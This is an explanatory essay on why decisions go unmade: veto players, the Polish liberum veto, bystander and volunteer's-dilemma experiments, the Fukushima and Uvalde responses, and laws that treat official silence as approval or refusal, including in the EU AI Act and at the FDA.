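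Real officials are seldom independent. If they read the same file and apply the same standards, they will tend to approve the same applications. If they always agree, the chance of ten signatures is still 90%, and extra officials only add delay. If their interests conflict, however, the chance can be lower than 35%. A deeper channel might please the harbour authority and alarm the environment agency. If each of the ten officials rejects a different tenth of the applications, none gets through, even though each official approves 90% of them.

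The calculation also assumes that a refusal is final. An applicant who can revise the plan and try again is more likely to succeed, but the process takes longer.

### Too many owners

Private owners can block a project in much the same way. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), the legal scholar Michael Heller asked why many Moscow shops stood empty in the early 1990s while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. He found that different bodies held the rights to sell a shop, to lease it, to collect its rent and to decide its use, so a trader needed all of them to agree. Heller called this an *anticommons*, meaning property that people underuse because too many of them can keep others out. It is the opposite of a commons, such as an open pasture, which people overuse because nobody can keep others out.

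This can happen even if no owner opposes the use. For example, a private road might attract 100 drivers if it were free and lose one driver for every cent of toll. A single owner would earn the most by charging 50 cents, which would bring in 50 drivers and $25. If the road were divided among nine owners who set separate tolls, each would do best by charging 10 cents, given what the others charged. The total toll would then be 90 cents, only ten drivers would come, and the owners would earn $9 between them. Drivers and owners would both be worse off, because an owner who raises the toll ignores the income that the other eight lose.

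The calculation assumes that the owners never negotiate, and laboratory evidence suggests that negotiation helps. In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (2009), John Cadigan and colleagues had participants bargain over deals that needed several people's agreement. The six versions varied the bargaining procedure, the number of rounds and whether delay cost money. Holding out for a better share was common in every version and profitable on average. But when the players had several rounds, nearly all the deals eventually went through, and the total gains were larger than in the single-round versions, even when delay was costly. This suggests that holdouts often delay a deal without preventing it, at least in small groups where everyone knows that there is something to share. Moscow's traders, by contrast, had to deal with public bodies whose officials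 might gain nothing from an agreement.

### The Polish parliament

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, had a veto about as strong as a veto can be. Under the *liberum veto*, one deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. *Towards Partition* (Lukowski 1985) counts 37 sessions between 1697 and 1762, of which only twelve passed any laws. Deputies formally used the veto in sixteen of the others, and the remaining nine failed because of filibusters or procedural difficulties.

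This fits the theory that more veto players mean less change. But eleven of the twelve productive sessions took place under Augustus II, who died in 1733. Under his son, Augustus III, only the session of 1736 passed laws. Every deputy had a veto under both kings, so the veto alone can't explain the decline.

Rivalry at home and interference from abroad explain more of it. *Between Liberty and Crisis* (Perłakowski, 2021) describes how Russia, often with Prussia, had sessions broken up to keep the Commonwealth weak. For several years French diplomats also aimed to make every session under this dynasty fail. The 1726 session succeeded partly because the Russian and Prussian envoys did not cooperate. In 1744 the king's court and the powerful Czartoryski family backed plans to enlarge the army and reform the treasury, but Russia would not tolerate a stronger Commonwealth and wrecked the session.

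Foreign courts needed only one willing deputy to block legislation in the Sejm, though a list of formal veto players would leave them out because they had no vote. Under majority rule they would have had to persuade half the chamber. Russia also wanted something very close to the existing situation, a weak neighbour with a small army. In Tsebelis's model, a player like that will block almost any change, whatever the others want.

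Deputies knew the system was failing. Kołodziej (2019), in *Parlamentaryzm doby Jana III Sobieskiego*, finds that nobles were already looking for legal remedies in the late seventeenth century, under King John III Sobieski. They would not change the veto, so the remedies achieved little, and successful sessions took months of deliberation. This looks very much like Scharpf's trap, except that many nobles also valued the veto as part of their liberty.

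Nobles could get round the unanimity rule by forming a *confederation*, a league whose assemblies could decide by majority. Another way was to settle everything beforehand. The so-called Silent Sejm of 1717 met for a single day to approve terms, including a permanent army budget, that the king and a confederation had negotiated over several months. According to a popular account, Russian soldiers surrounded the building and forbade anyone to speak. Perłakowski rejects this, noting that deputies discussed the texts and even vetoed some resolutions.

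Lukowski argues that deputies could use the veto so widely only because the great families were evenly matched. In 1764 the Czartoryskis broke the stalemate with Russian military backing and pushed through reforms. The constitution of May 1791 abolished the veto. Russian troops invaded a year later, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up all of the country. The veto had helped keep the Commonwealth weak for decades, but an earlier repeal might not have saved it, because its neighbours were also prepared to use force.

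### What a veto protects

The Polish nobles had a reason to value the veto. A majority can tax, expropriate or persecute a minority, and a veto lets the minority refuse. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed this protection against its drawbacks. They asked what voting rule a person would choose before knowing which side of future votes they would be on.

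They drew two curves. One shows the harm a person can expect from decisions others make against his or her wishes. It falls as a rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero when everyone must. The other shows the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. It rises as the rule requires more people to agree, steeply so near unanimity, where each holdout can demand a lot in return for agreeing. The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

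Some invented numbers show how this works. In a group of ten, let *k* be the number who must agree. Suppose the expected harm is (10 − *k*)² and the effort of reaching agreement, measured in the same units, is *k*². The total is lowest when *k* is 5, at 50. Unanimity brings it to 100. Now suppose the decision is more dangerous, such as whether the group may seize a member's house, and the harm is four times as great. The total is then 125 under a rule of five and still 100 under unanimity, and a rule of eight gives the lowest total, 80. A group might therefore sensibly use different rules for different decisions, and a simple majority has no special status.

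Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning supports strong vetoes where a majority could do grave harm and agreement is fairly easy to reach. It is weaker where the harm comes from inaction. If a factory is poisoning a river and its owner can veto any new rule, unanimity protects the owner but not the neighbours. The harm curve reaches zero at unanimity only because it leaves out the harm people suffer when a group fails to act.

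Tsebelis similarly says that whether people like stability depends on whether they like the existing policy. He also mentions an argument popular with economists, that a government should be able to promise not to change rules that people have relied on. An investor who builds a power station wants to know that the next parliament can't easily rewrite the contract. This is a good reason to make some promises hard to break, but it applies much less where nobody has relied on the existing rule.

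### Do more veto players mean less change?

An early test by Tsebelis covered 75 important labour laws passed in Western Europe between 1981 and 1991. Governments passed fewer of them when their veto players were further apart. When he analysed each type of government separately, however, the effect was statistically significant only for *minimal winning* coalitions, in which every party's votes are needed for a majority. The sample was also small, and later studies of lawmaking had mixed results. One study of whether 17 democracies ratified international labour conventions found no support for the theory.

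Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, assembled a much larger sample of about 5,600 reforms to social, labour, economic and tax policy, drawn from more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit and the OECD. The sample covers 13 countries over about twenty years. They used election manifestos to place the governing parties on a left–right scale and measured the distance between the two furthest apart.

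Across all governments, this distance had no clear effect on the number of reforms. In minimal winning coalitions, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties were closest together to about 14 when they were furthest apart. For other governments, the estimated effect was slightly positive but very uncertain.

The difference between types of government makes sense, because when a coalition has more parties than it needs for a majority, the others can sometimes outvote one of them. A minority government needs votes from the opposition, which the researchers did not count among the veto players. The result therefore supports the basic idea that change is harder when the people who must consent are far apart, but not Tsebelis's working assumption that every governing party has a veto. Other scholars had already questioned that assumption, and Tsebelis's own results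 pointed the same way, so Angelova and colleagues did not invent this explanation to rescue the theory.

They also found that governments introduced about a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank, and more when their politics differed sharply from those of their predecessors. Both results fit the example in which policy starts at 12, where every party would gain from moving it. But the researchers counted each measure separately, even when several came in one package, so ten small changes to benefits count for more than a single overhaul of the pension system. The count therefore cannot fully distinguish a divided coalition that passes fewer reforms from one that passes larger bargains with fewer parts.

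Policy may change even when a legislature is deadlocked, because someone else may make the decision. Tsebelis argues that courts gain freedom when legislators are too divided to overrule them, and gives the US Supreme Court's rulings on school segregation as an example. In Europe, he says, the Court of Justice drove integration forward while governments needed unanimity to pass laws. He cites research that found the court became less active after governments adopted qualified majority voting in 1987. On this evidence, a government that vetoed a European law before 1987 could not be sure of keeping the existing policy, because judges might change it.

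## When several people could act and each holds back

A decision can go unmade even when nobody objects and any one of several people could make it alone. Each of them notices the problem and hopes, or assumes, that someone else will deal with it. One cause is that people feel less obliged to act when others could act too, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*.

### A seizure over the intercom

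In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese on a New York street, and the New York Times reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing. Later research has cast doubt on that account. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the police file shows that some bystanders tried to help. But the story led Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, to test whether people are slower to help when they know others are present.

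In one experiment, 72 students each sat alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss college life with other students. The other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. One of the recorded speakers said he was prone to seizures. On his second turn, he began to choke, begged for help and said he was going to die.

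Of the students who thought that only they could hear him, 85% reported the seizure before the microphone cut out. The figure was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed four others were. Everyone in the first group eventually reported it, but more than a third of the last group never did.

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. They seemed to Darley and Latané to be still undecided about helping when the experiment ended after six minutes. Other listeners made it easier to remain undecided, because they shared the responsibility and any blame, and because one of them might already have gone for help. The students said the other listeners had not affected what they did, so asking officials why they held back may reveal little.

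Even with five listeners, the victim was still likely to get help. If each listener has a 31% chance of helping, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. The main difference is that help comes later. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having received help, while a victim with five had no chance.

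### Does anybody help?

Many later experiments found the same reluctance in individuals. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others modestly reduced helping, by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations, perhaps because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of the participants who were alone went to help her, against 6% of those who had company. When he was large and threatening, the figures were 44% and 40%.

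*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined how often victims of public conflicts get help, using 219 street-camera recordings from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts, and each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%.

The researchers counted even a calming gesture as an intervention. The recordings came from city surveillance cameras in nightlife and business districts, so the intervention rate may be lower elsewhere. The researchers also did not test whether each person was less willing to help in a crowd. Most people still held back, since on average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. A victim can be fairly safe in a mostly passive crowd if one person's help is enough.

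A case file in an office is in some ways more like the seizure than the street fight, because colleagues often cannot see whether anyone has picked it up and nothing about it looks dangerous. But Stalder, who re-examined a 1981 review of bystander experiments, found that when bystanders could not communicate freely, victims were more likely to get help from a group than from one person.

### The volunteer's dilemma

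People may also calculate that it is better to hold back. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts bears a cost. Suppose a shared computer system has failed and any one of *n* employees could report it. Everyone gains *b* when the system works again, and reporting the failure costs *c*, which is less than *b*.

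An employee who reports the fault is sure of *b* − *c*. One who keeps quiet gets the full *b* if somebody else reports it and nothing otherwise. If everyone keeps quiet with the same probability *q*, the chance that all the others do so is *q*^(*n*−1), and keeping quiet is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing behaviour alone, the two choices must be worth the same:

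*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The probability that nobody reports the fault is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table shows the results when the cost is a fifth of the benefit.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

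For any employee, the chance that all the others keep quiet is 20% whatever the size of the group, because at any other figure either reporting or keeping quiet would be clearly better. The fault goes unreported if that employee keeps quiet too. In a large group, any one employee is nearly certain to keep quiet, so the chance that nobody reports the fault approaches 20%.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Every employee loses the same amount by reporting and gains the same amount if anyone reports, and knows that this is true of the others. They choose only once, all at the same time, and cannot talk to each other. One report is enough, and anyone who makes a second loses just as much but achieves nothing. Employees care only about their own payoffs.

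The game also has equilibria in which one person acts for certain and the rest do nothing. Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, points out that these pose a bargaining problem because everyone would prefer someone else to volunteer. With a benefit of 100 and a cost of 20, ten employees who choose at random, as in the table, each get 80 on average, the same as if all of them had reported the fault. If they drew lots to pick one person to report it, they would average 98. Diekmann found that the game has a definitive rational answer only when the players can communicate freely.

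Without communication, the employees would do best if each reported the fault with a probability of 35% instead of 16%. The fault would then go unreported only about 1% of the time. But this plan would be hard to sustain, because each employee could gain by keeping quiet while the others followed it.

### How people play it

Experiments support the prediction that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but mostly contradict the prediction that larger groups more often end up with no volunteer. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

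An experiment in Copenhagen suggests why people hold back when others could also act. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), each "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up four points to stop the loss. The bystanders knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so confusion about whether there was an emergency could not explain a delay.

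| Bystanders | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 98.2% |

Most of the difference between groups came from people who waited a few seconds for someone else to pay. About 30% of participants never helped, which the basic model does not allow for. A single bystander had a substantial chance of being one of these people, but four bystanders were very unlikely all to be. Victims in larger groups also got help slightly sooner on average, though this could be due to chance.

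Acting is seldom equally hard for everyone, and this can settle who should act. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, notes that the equilibrium in which people choose at random then has an absurd implication, that if three people see someone drowning and only one can swim, the non-swimmers should be more likely to jump in. He tested this with students in Mannheim, who each answered one version of the game for money. When acting cost one member of a pair 10 and the other 50, only 5% of those with the low cost held back, compared with 81% of those with the high cost. In pairs where both had a cost of 50, 39% held back.

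If the choices in each pair were independent, both members would hold back about 4% of the time in the unequal pairs and 15% in the equal ones. A large difference in cost therefore worked much like appointing one member to act. A small difference did not have this effect in groups of five, where 70% of students whose cost was 40 held back even though acting cost each of the others 50. Likewise, a slightly better-qualified official may not realise that colleagues are relying on her.

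### The personal cost of deciding

Acting may damage an official's career. At the Bangkok firm in *The Decision Nobody Made*, managers took a personal risk if they suspended work during the floods, but none if they said nothing. One team leader told his staff to stay at home, and the firm did not notice any difference. Other managers apparently had the authority to do the same.

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration to see how common such self-protection is. They called a decision defensive if the manager knowingly passed over the best option for the organisation in favour of one that protected the manager. On average, managers reported that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17% said that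 at least half of their decisions were defensive.

One manager kept a senior colleague on the team to avoid a conflict, although he expected severe consequences, and reported that some services had stalled for 16 months. Avoiding conflict was the most common theme in the examples (35%), followed by giving in to pressure from superiors (19%). Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams responded to failure by looking for its causes rather than for someone to blame. This was only a correlation, and all the survey's measures together explained about 13% of the variation between managers.

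The sample is also uncertain. The administration had about 20,000 managers with staff under them, and the invitation passed down level by level, so the researchers could only estimate that between 1,500 and 2,700 received it. They suspect that managers who expected embarrassing answers did not pass it on, which would make the figures too low. But people with a grievance about defensive decisions may have been keener to take part.

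The survey asked about choosing a second-best option, which is still a decision, so it does not measure how often officials fail to decide. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, uses a wider definition that includes officials who do nothing for fear of personal loss. Blame could plausibly produce both. In a later scenario experiment with 315 managers, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (*Coping with uncertainty*, 2025) found that managers decided more defensively when speaking up in a team felt unsafe and its leader also seemed inauthentic. This is better evidence that the working climate causes defensive decisions, but the experiment did not study silence either.

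### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials.

Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed, and to accept ignorance or compulsion as an excuse only in some circumstances. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because subordinates decide a great deal and a minister may know little about it. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the clerk who objected the same as the director who pressed ahead.

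This is harder to apply when nobody acted, because everyone who might have stepped in contributed in the same way. Thompson was asking whom to blame afterwards, but the answer also affects how officials behave beforehand. If they expect an inquiry to spread the blame across forty people, each has less to fear from keeping quiet. Two inquiries into emergencies show how hard it is to distinguish people who could not act from people who could have but did not.

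### Fukushima: who could order what

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out nearly all the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down. *The Decision Nobody Made* blames missing authority. It says the head office of TEPCO, the plant's owner, neither ordered the necessary measures nor gave the plant manager the power to order them. The official investigations, including one commissioned by Japan's parliament and published in 2012, give a more complicated account.

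One measure was venting, which releases radioactive steam so that pressure does not burst the structure around the reactor. Soon after midnight, the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, told staff to prepare to vent the first reactor. TEPCO's head office and the government had agreed by about 1:30 a.m., and the industry minister formally ordered it at 6:50 a.m. The pressure did not fall until about 2:30 p.m.

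Everyone whose approval mattered had given it by early morning, so missing authority cannot explain most of that delay. The workers had to open valves without power, in darkness and high radiation, and their manuals did not cover the situation. They also waited for word that nearby residents had left. Ministers suspected TEPCO of stalling, and Prime Minister Naoto Kan flew to the plant that morning. The parliamentary commission criticised this kind of intervention for taking up managers' time and confusing the chain of command.

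The other measure was pumping in seawater, which would destroy the reactor's commercial value. Yoshida ordered it on the afternoon of 12 March, when fresh water was running out. An explosion then damaged the equipment, and pumping began shortly after 7 p.m. A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office phoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the prime minister had not yet approved it, and head office went along with this. Yoshida quietly told his staff to keep pumping, then announced a halt over the video link.

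Japanese law made the company responsible for the response inside the plant, and Yoshida was leading it. He had authority and used it, but other people behaved as though their consent was necessary too. Their behaviour was closer to an improvised veto than to diffusion of responsibility. The blog post's claim that his disobedience probably saved Tokyo is doubtful, because the first reactor's core had already melted and TEPCO later found that much of the water had leaked into other pipes before reaching the reactor.

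Bad information did more damage in the first hours. Staff at the plant and at head office believed that a backup cooling system on the first reactor was working when it had largely stopped, so they had no reason to order a remedy. The government's investigation committee linked this mistake to a lack of training on the system. The parliamentary commission also concluded that more knowledge of severe accidents and better training would have made the response more effective.

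### Uvalde: 376 officers and no commander

On 24 May 2022 a gunman entered Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, and killed 19 children and two teachers. Police officers reached the classrooms within minutes but drew back when he fired at them. A team led by Border Patrol agents went in and killed him about 77 minutes after he had entered the school. A committee of the Texas House of Representatives reported that July that 376 officers had come to the school.

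Somebody had the authority here too, because the school district's written plan put its police chief, Pete Arredondo, in command during such an attack. He was among the first to arrive, but he had left his radios behind and later said he had not considered himself in charge. He treated the gunman as a barricaded suspect, which seemed to leave time to wait for equipment and search for keys. The committee found that the classroom door was probably unlocked and that nobody had checked.

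The other officers did not strictly need his order. Since the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, American police training has taught officers to confront an active shooter at once, without waiting for a commander. Senior officers from other agencies could have set up a command post or offered to take over, but the committee found that none did. Many of them assumed that somebody else was in charge. This looks very much like diffusion of responsibility, except that the officers could see one another. Those who saw colleagues waiting may have thought there was a reason to wait.

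The volunteer's dilemma fits less well, because an officer who went through the door might have died, and one officer might not have been enough. The officers also had different information. Children were calling the emergency line from inside the classrooms, and some officers learned of this but, according to the committee, Arredondo did not. Some officers who arrived later heard, wrongly, that the chief was in the room with the gunman. An officer who believed that had a better excuse for waiting than one who knew that wounded children were calling for help.

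Training is a weaker excuse, though the reports differ somewhat on it. The committee said officers had failed to follow their active-shooter training. In a 2024 review, the U.S. Department of Justice also thought the most important failure was not treating the attack as an active shooting throughout. But it noted that the agencies had not prepared together, and it faulted some local training for suggesting that such an attack could turn into a hostage or barricade situation. An officer with that training might have thought waiting was correct.

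### What naming one person can fix

In both emergencies the posts were filled, unlike the vacant seats on American commissions. At Fukushima the main problems were physical obstacles, poor information and people who interfered with the manager in charge. Clear assignment of command would have helped most at Uvalde, but the district's written plan already provided it. The plan failed because the person it named did not take command, and nobody else asked who had.

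An assignment works only if the named person knows about it and colleagues can tell whether that person has acted. In Darley and Latané's experiment, the students who thought they were alone had no doubt that it was up to them to act, and all of them reported the seizure. A manager can come closer to that certainty by writing "Maria decides by Friday" on the file instead of sending it to a shared inbox. Maria may still lack the facts she needs or the skill to judge them.

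Putting her name on the file may also make her more defensive. She can no longer share the blame with colleagues, so if the organisation looks for culprits, she has a stronger reason to choose whatever is easiest to justify. The German survey suggests that defensiveness depends partly on how a team treats mistakes, which naming her does not change.

Naming only one person also gives up the main advantage of a group. In Campos-Mercade's experiment, a quarter of victims with a single bystander got no help, compared with about 2% of those with four. An organisation can keep some of that protection by naming a deputy who must take over at a fixed time if the first person has not acted. The deputy does not have to guess whether to step in if both people know the time and the deputy can see whether a decision has been made.

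## What a missing answer is taken to mean

Legislators can give a missed deadline a consequence without having a deputy take over, by stating in advance what silence will count as. If it counts as a yes, which lawyers call *tacit approval*, the applicant can go ahead, and anyone who objects has to challenge the approval. If it counts as a no, the applicant must still wait but can appeal against the refusal. Silence may also have no legal effect, which leaves the applicant with neither permission nor a refusal to appeal against.

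### France reverses its rule

French judges began treating silence as a refusal in the nineteenth century, to help people who were waiting for a decision. A court could annul an official's decision but could not hear a complaint that the official had failed to make one, so an official could keep a citizen out of court by ignoring the request. From 1864, a citizen who had heard nothing for four months could treat the request as refused and sue. The French Sénat's *L'administration au service des usagers* (2021) calls the implied refusal a legal fiction made necessary by this limit on the courts. The rule was also cautious, because citizens could not gain a right through an official's silence alone.

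In 2000, the French parliament cut the time after which an unanswered request counted as refused to two months. In 2013, as part of President François Hollande's "simplification shock", it reversed the rule, so that two months of silence now means yes.

Tacit approval can only answer a yes-or-no question. If an office ignores an application to build a house, the law can treat the permit as granted, but an ignored claim for compensation leaves the amount undecided, and French law exempts most financial requests from tacit approval. The third reading, that the office has taken no position, applies when a local council asks the state's representative for a formal legal opinion and receives no reply within three months.

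The new rule can also harm people who never applied for anything. If an office loses a file, the applicant gains a right that a neighbour who made an identical request may have been properly denied. A tacit permit leaves no document, so people who would have challenged it may not hear of it in time. French law therefore requires offices to publicise some requests while they are pending.

Partly for these reasons, the 2013 law came with broad exceptions. Silence still means refusal when approval would conflict with national security, public order or France's international commitments, and in disputes between the state and its staff. The government can also add exceptions by decree for "good administration", which could cover almost anything.

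A government report in 2019 counted 1,148 procedures in which silence meant yes, or 38% of the total, up from 303 before the reform. The legal scholar Armand Desprairies counted 1,377 out of 3,009, or 46%. On either count, the official principle did not apply to most procedures six years after Parliament adopted it. Both counts treat all procedures equally, whether ten people use them each year or thousands do. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament cited studies suggesting that the exceptions exclude the great majority of requests. None of this evidence shows whether offices now answer faster, which was much of the reform's purpose.

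Applicants may struggle to find out which rule covers them, since the 2019 report found no complete list. Even judges disagreed about a very large dairy farm in northern France, known as the farm of a thousand cows. A court in Amiens held that the administration's silence amounted to approval. The appeal court and then the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that it was a refusal. Relying on a tacit permit is a serious risk for a business when only a court can settle whether the permit exists.

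Deguergue (2015), in *Le silence … en droit administratif français*, reported that legal scholars unanimously opposed the reform. Their complaints about its complexity seem fair, but an applicant with a simple request may still be better off, because silence may now bring a permit rather than grounds for a lawsuit.

### Tacit approval in EU law, and a deemed refusal

France was partly following the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), known as the Services Directive, which covers permits for many businesses, from builders to tour guides. Each authority must publish a time limit for its answer and may extend it only once. If the limit passes without an answer, the business has its authorisation. Governments can set a different rule for an overriding reason of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties.

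That exception gave governments wide discretion. Germany wrote tacit approval into its general law on administrative procedure, but only for cases where another law calls for it. The Netherlands granted permits automatically for many building projects until January 2024, when its new Environment and Planning Act ended the practice for most of them. The European Court of Auditors (2026) found that some countries had implemented the directive late and that the European Commission had struggled to enforce the single market's rules on services. These findings concern those rules in general, so they are only indirect evidence about tacit approval.

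The EU uses the opposite default for its own files. An EU institution should answer a request for a document within fifteen working days. If it doesn't, the person can ask it to reconsider, and a second silence counts as a refusal, which the person can challenge in court or before the European Ombudsman. This makes sense for documents, since nobody can take back a confidential file released by default. But it puts little pressure on the institution to reply. In 2023 the Ombudsman found that the Commission's delays in handling these second requests were systemic and amounted to maladministration.

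English planning law has much the same weakness, since appeals are slow and an applicant who wants to stay on good terms with the council may just keep waiting. A deemed refusal gives people with time and money a useful route to a judge or a minister, but for everyone else it is hard to tell apart from silence that has no effect.

### Silence between governments

Diplomats use a form of tacit approval called the *silence procedure*. Someone circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft passes unless a member objects in time. Diplomats call such an objection "breaking silence".

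NATO decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The silence procedure keeps that veto but makes it more awkward to use, because a government that objects has to put its name to the objection, usually in writing, while one with mild doubts can stay quiet. This discourages half-hearted vetoes but does little to stop determined ones. In February 2003, NATO's secretary general used the procedure for a plan to start preparing Turkey's defence before the Iraq war, and France, Belgium and Germany objected. The allies reached agreement six days later in a committee on which France did not sit.

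At the United Nations, the same procedure made it harder to reach decisions. The General Assembly normally decides by a simple or two-thirds majority vote. When the Covid-19 pandemic stopped it from meeting in March 2020, members agreed that its president could circulate drafts for at least 72 hours and treat them as adopted if nobody objected, which gave each of the 193 members a veto. A resolution calling for global solidarity against the virus passed this way on 2 April, but a rival Russian draft, which criticised sanctions, failed because several governments objected. In June, Britain, the United States, India and three other countries broke silence on a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary because one phrase resembled a Chinese government slogan.

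Whether a silence procedure speeds up decisions depends on the rule it replaces. It saves a meeting and discourages casual objections if unanimity was already required, but if a majority could have decided, it lets one member block the rest. In either case, a small mission with three diplomats may be too busy to read a proposal and so consent to it by default.

Shipping has perhaps the best record with tacit approval. The main treaty on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, covers equipment and precautions such as lifeboats, fire protection and radios, and has to keep up with changes in ships. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the treaty's members had formally accepted it. Governments adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to come into force.

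Most governments did not oppose these amendments, which their own delegates had helped to write. But formal acceptance needed a ministry's attention and sometimes a parliament's, and an item about fire doors could wait for years. Each new member of the treaty also raised the number of acceptances needed to reach two-thirds.

Governments gave up on amending the old treaty and wrote a new one in 1974 that reversed the default by treating silence as acceptance. An amendment to its technical rules now counts as accepted on a set date, normally two years after governments receive it and never less than one, unless more than a third of the members object or the objectors control at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments can take effect quickly under this system. In December 2002, governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in response to the attacks of 11 September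 2001, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

The treaty's default works better than France's rule because experts from the member governments examine, debate and adopt each amendment before the period for objections starts. A government that objects in time is also generally not bound, even if the amendment takes effect for the others. A neighbour of a building site with a tacit permit has neither protection. However, the treaty's default does not guarantee compliance, because a government that never noticed an amendment is unlikely to have trained inspectors to enforce it.

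### Thirty days to answer an AI company

The EU's AI Act also allows tacit approval when a company wants to test a "high-risk" AI system on the public before selling it. High-risk systems include many of those used in policing, border control and critical infrastructure. Under *Article 60*, the company must send a testing plan to the national authority that supervises the market. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the test and the plan count as approved. Where national law does not provide for tacit approval, the company still needs an actual authorisation.

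The European Union amended the article in July 2026 to also cover AI in products such as medical devices, but did not change the 30-day rule. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

The effect of silence can therefore vary by country. Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), contains the specific rule that German procedure requires for tacit approval. A company that hears nothing for 30 days after the plan arrives can begin, while in a country without tacit approval it would have to keep waiting. An industry association, the KI Bundesverband, had welcomed the German rule in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) as a strong signal against delays that hold back innovation.

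The EU AI Act's *Article 60a*, new in 2026, lets governments permit tests of AI in cars, aircraft and other products that have their own safety regimes, but requires the company and the authority to agree on the plan. It carries over many of Article 60's conditions but not its rule of tacit approval, so a carmaker whose plan gets no reply has no permission to test.

Where silence counts as approval, several other checks remain. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more, and the company must register it. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the authority can inspect a test and stop it later. These conditions make a mistaken approval easier to correct than one for a finished building. They help less if the authority was silent because it had too few staff to read the plan, since it will probably have too few to inspect the test.

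Neither the EU nor the German text defines what counts as an answer. An authority short of time might write on day 29 to ask for more documents, and the company would then have trouble arguing that it had received no answer. An American regulator once used a very similar rule in this way.

### Deadlines and drug safety

Under a 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale in the United States 60 days after the company applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing it, thought the evidence of safety was poor. She kept telling the company that the application was incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. She was still doing so when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended approval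 by default and required the FDA to approve each new drug before it could be sold.

Companies then complained of long waits. Since 1992 they have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has accepted targets for acting on applications, originally twelve months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. If the agency misses a target, the drug stays off the market, so silence has no legal effect. But the agency has to defend its record when Congress renews the fees, which gives it a strong reason to finish on time.

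In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

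Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, and reclassifying a few drugs could change the result a lot. FDA staff wrote to the journal that Carpenter and colleagues had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own records did not support the association. The researchers defended their conclusion.

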